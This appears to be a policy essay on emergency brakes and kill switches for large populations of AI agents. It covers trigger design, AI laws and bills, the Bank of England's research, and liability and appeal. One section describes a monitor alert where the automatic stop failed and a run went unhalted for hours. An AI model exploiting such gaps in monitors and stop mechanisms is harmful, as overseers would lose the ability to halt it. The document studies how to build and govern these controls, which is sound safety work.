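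A marketplace that slows its agents loses customers to competitors that don't. An industry body can remove this reason for not braking by having all marketplaces follow the same rule, as US exchanges do for trading halts. The risk is that the largest members write a rule that suits them, since households and small deployers would have no seat on the body.

A sector regulator can recognise a shortage of electricity or a run on a bank, and it can require companies to install a brake, but it would usually be too slow to trigger one. Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee told a parliamentary committee in October 2025 that if the Bank found a problem with AI in markets, it would tend to raise its concerns with the firms involved first and then speak to regulators (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). That is reasonable for a risk that grows over months,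 but it would not stop a surge that lasts minutes.

A national AI authority could oversee model providers that no sector regulator supervises, and it could coordinate a response when a surge affects several sectors. But an authority that spends most of its time testing models would have little basis for deciding how many switching requests should trigger a stop at an energy site.

International bodies could help align national rules, so that agents stopped in one country do not continue running in another. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from major economies, has drawn up 12 practices for responsible AI adoption, covering subjects such as testing and incident management. It cannot compel firms to follow them.

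In the energy market, the regulator could sensibly approve the threshold and require every large comparison site to install the brake. Each site's software would trigger and release it under a published rule. Someone independent of the regulator and the sites would review each use of the brake, because the regulator would share responsibility for a bad threshold.

### The stop that did not act

OpenAI's own report on a case from September 2026 shows how a stop can fail even when one company has the power to set, trigger and release it. A monitor raised an alert within 12 minutes, but the automatic stop did not halt the run. People stopped it about two and a half hours later, amid confusion over whether they should.

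Deciding to stop the run therefore took up most of the delay. In August, OpenAI had set a limit of 30 minutes for showing that a severe alert is false, and the run continued for about five times that long. OpenAI owned the systems and did not have to consult competitors or regulators first, so a stop that required several organisations to agree could easily take longer.

The case concerned one company's run, but a brake on a whole population would have the same weakness. An automatic trigger needs regular tests, and people need to know in advance who takes over if it fails and what that person should do when in doubt. OpenAI's plan after the July break-in included a more centralised incident response, which addresses who decides. The grid operators' rule goes further because it makes stopping a duty and is meant to protect the person who does it.

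### A machine or a person

Speed is the obvious argument for an automatic trigger. In the energy example, a million requests arrive within minutes, before a duty manager could read the alert and join a call. A machine also applies the same rule to large and small customers, and fear of blame for a false trip can't delay it. In *Agents of change*, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, makes a related point about individual actions. She says that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do is unlikely to be realistic.

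People can use information that the signal leaves out. A manager at the comparison site could call retailer A and learn that it has bought enough electricity for everyone. A person may also notice a danger that nobody planned for, such as agents passing one another an unsafe plan while traffic stays normal.

Whether a brake is worth using can depend on whether agents restart or stay stopped when nobody makes a decision. The earlier brake pauses agents for ten minutes at a cost of $50,000, and one pause in 27 prevents a $2 million loss. Those 27 pauses cost $1.35 million, so the brake is worth using. But if the agents stay stopped until a person approves their release, each pause might last 30 minutes. At the same cost per minute, the 27 pauses would then cost $4.05 million, more than twice the loss they prevent.

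A short pause should therefore end automatically unless there is a reason to extend it. The software could extend it for up to perhaps an hour while the signal stayed above the threshold. After that, a named person would have to justify extending it further. People should also be able to trigger the brake themselves, for dangers that the signal misses.

More drastic measures need a human decision. Shutting down a widely used model would interrupt hospitals, shops and software companies at once, so a false trip would do far more harm than a ten-minute queue. Similarly, under US law a computer can stop the stock market for 15 minutes, or for the rest of the day after a 20% fall, but closing an exchange for weeks takes an order from the SEC.

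### One switch or many

A central switch makes the response consistent. Suppose ten marketplaces each have their own brake, and each brake works in 95% of emergencies. If failures are independent, all ten work in about 60% of emergencies (0.95¹⁰). In the other 40%, at least one marketplace stays open, and agents stopped elsewhere may move there. A single switch with the same reliability would stop all ten in 95% of emergencies.

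But when the central switch fails, it fails everywhere, and when it trips by mistake, customers have no alternative. It is also a more attractive target to capture or disable.

In load shedding, relays apply a common rule but trigger separately, which works because they can all measure the same grid frequency. Marketplaces could copy this arrangement only if they shared a reliable total of agent activity, and each would need a fallback for when that total was missing.

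Some financial markets have a similar problem. Adrian (2026) warns in a paper for the European Central Bank's annual forum that circuit breakers and kill switches may be less effective in private or fragmented markets than on exchanges. AI could bring fast automated trading to those markets before they have comparable safeguards.

### What laws and bills can stop

Most AI laws and bills apply to a model or the company that develops it. None of those below requires a brake triggered by the combined activity of many companies' agents:

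| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Power to stop or slow | Applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with rules starting in stages | The European Commission can seek a model's restriction or withdrawal | One provider's model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No emergency power | Large developers |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No emergency power | Large developers |
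| AI Kill Switch Act | House bill | The government could order a slowdown, suspension or shutdown | One developer's models, or several by separate orders |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Two bills and a discussion draft | The government could block dangerous models | One developer's model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Confidential draft, leaked in October | The government could block a model after convincing a court | One developer's model |

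The EU AI Act comes closest to recognising the problem. Its definition of systemic risk includes harms that can spread at scale, but its remedies apply to individual providers. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine the provider if it does not comply. Article 14 requires that people be able to interrupt a high-risk AI system with a "stop" button or something similar, but many companies could each have such a button and still have no way to stop their systems together.

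SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. A surge of switching by agents running on five companies' models would fit this definition poorly, even if the combined losses were large.

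The RAISE Act shortens the reporting period to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Incident reports can help with review and setting future thresholds, but they arrive long after a brake would need to act.

U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the most direct attempt to create a power to stop AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The bill would amend the Homeland Security Act to require certain companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their technology. It covers AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action, bipartisan House bill* (2026).

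Under a bipartisan House bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order the AI developers it covers to slow, suspend or shut down models that might cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). A national authority would therefore decide when to trigger the brake, and developers would have to build it. One supporter argues that no law now guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models when they malfunction (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran introduce bill*).

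An order to slow a model could work as a crude population-level brake, with the same gaps and side effects as any brake at a model provider. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that businesses that depend on the models are worried about the prospect of such orders. The trigger would also be a government finding that a model is dangerous rather than a count of switching requests, and the energy surge might not involve a dangerous model.

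Three other federal proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. Representative Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER AI Act in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, and cited the Hugging Face break-in as evidence that Congress was falling behind, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the other two proposals with her revised version, which sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

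Approving each model before release cannot prevent a surge among models that passed their tests, because the danger comes from how many agents act together. The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act might encourage developers to build brakes, but it would be hard to apply when every agent did what its user asked.

Anthropic's draft bill gives the government the least freedom to act. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. This protects against political misuse, but a court hearing would take far too long to stop a market surge.

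Financial law already goes further than any of these measures. The EU's MiFID II rules require exchanges to be able to halt trading after a large price move in a short period, and require firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their outstanding orders immediately. These duties apply to AI agents on an exchange, as they do to all algorithmic traders. No comparable general duty exists for marketplaces where agents buy insurance or book hotels.

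### The Bank of England's work

The Bank of England has considered a population-level brake more directly than most public bodies. In March 2026 its Financial Policy Committee asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority to do more work on agents in payments and financial markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026).

In her June speech, Breeden said that joint research could examine whether markets need a guardrail that, like a circuit breaker, could restrict or halt all trading. She also asked whether developers could build public policy goals into trading agents' objectives.

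The Bank runs the research, called Project Logos, with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes a simulated market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers compare the models' decisions with those of managers that follow simple rules, and look for conditions that make the models act more or less alike. BIS says the project also aims to test interventions that shape the agents' behaviour. It started in June and was still under way at its last public update.

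Breeden described a brake for when "faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Requiring proof of a fault to trigger it would give up the main advantage of a population-level brake. Agents could also speed up bank withdrawals even if each one worked as intended. Business Quarter reports that the committee recognised this danger in November.

Such a guardrail could also stop only the agents' orders. Wang and Saxena's order freeze prevented most of the damage in their simulation without stopping other traders. Regulators would need to recognise the agents' orders. MiFID II already requires traders to flag orders that algorithms generate, but the flag would not separate language-model agents from older trading programs, so regulators would have to add a category.

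Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, favours acting before the rules are complete, as Popowicz (2026) reported in September in *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*. By November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was calling for robust access controls, monitoring and rigorous testing, but it announced no market-wide brake in its *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026). The committee also concluded that the UK's rules for critical third parties, outside companies that many financial firms depend on, would address only part of the risk from AI providers.

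There is still some time to prepare. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October, 46% of respondents used agents that could act within set restrictions, but only 2% gave agents broad autonomy. From March 2027, financial firms will have to report which outside suppliers they depend on. The reports could show regulators how many firms use the same model provider, which they would need to know to estimate how many agents might act together.

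### Preventing abuse

The power to stop agents is also a power to stop the people who use them. A government could halt agents that organise protests or collect evidence against officials, and call it an emergency measure. San Francisco's transit system, BART, did something similar in August 2011, when it turned off mobile phone service in some of its stations to disrupt a planned protest. California later passed a law that generally requires public bodies to get a court order before interrupting communications in this way. In an extreme emergency, they can act first but must apply to a court soon afterwards.

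The same approach would suit an emergency order to stop agents. The authority could act at once, but it would have to publish the evidence and defend the order before a judge within a day or two. Automatic halts need a different check, since no official decides to trigger them. The platform could store the readings that tripped the brake and give them to the reviewer, who could check whether the signal had crossed the threshold.

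### Liability and compensation

An operator that had to pay for every false trip would set its threshold too high or leave the brake switched off, while one that could never be sued might stop agents carelessly or for its own advantage. US law addresses this problem for exchanges by giving them immunity when they act as regulators. In 2005 a US appeals court ruled against a trading firm that sued Nasdaq for cancelling trades after a halt in one stock. In 2017 the same court refused to extend that immunity to services that exchanges sold to high-frequency traders.

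A similar distinction would work for agents. A platform that followed an approved rule in good faith would owe no damages for a false trip. It would lose this protection if it changed the threshold without approval, exempted its own agents or ignored a known fault in the signal. It should also be liable for failing to install or test a brake that the law required, because otherwise doing nothing would be the safest choice.

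An operator can be immune from lawsuits and still answer to regulators. The London Metal Exchange suspended nickel trading on the morning of the 2022 price rise and cancelled that day's trades. Two trading firms sued for about $470 million and lost, but the exchange still had to pay a regulator's fine. The Texas Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that the state's grid operator has sovereign immunity, which shields it from most private claims, so without regulators there could be little left to hold it to account.

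Compensation for small losses would cost more to administer than it was worth. If a false trip delays a saving of $2 a month by two days for a million households, each loses about 13 cents, and together they lose roughly $130,000. A family that has no electricity because its agent could not complete a switch has a much more serious claim. A small levy on agents' transactions could pay for a fund that covers losses above a set amount, without requiring claimants to prove fault.

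Fault would often be impossible to prove because, as Reid and colleagues point out, a harm with many contributing causes can leave the victim with nobody to sue. The Bank of England's committee also considers liability and compensation for agents' transactions unresolved. Companies will first have to establish which agent began a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had.

### Appeal and expiry

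No appeal can finish before a ten-minute pause ends. During a longer pause, a deployer needs to be able to request an exception, for example to finish booking a trip, from someone who can decide within minutes. A challenge to the halt itself can wait. Reviewers should judge the halt on the information available when it was triggered, as US courts do when they review an emergency order by the SEC. A halt that turned out to be unnecessary may still have been a reasonable response to the signal.

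An emergency order also needs an end date that the issuer cannot keep postponing. In the 1970s the SEC suspended trading in Canadian Javelin's shares for more than a year by issuing one ten-day order after another. The US Supreme Court ruled in *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) that the SEC could not keep renewing a suspension based on the same circumstances. A law could let a platform stop AI agents for an hour and a regulator stop them for a few days, and require new evidence and a court's approval for any extension.
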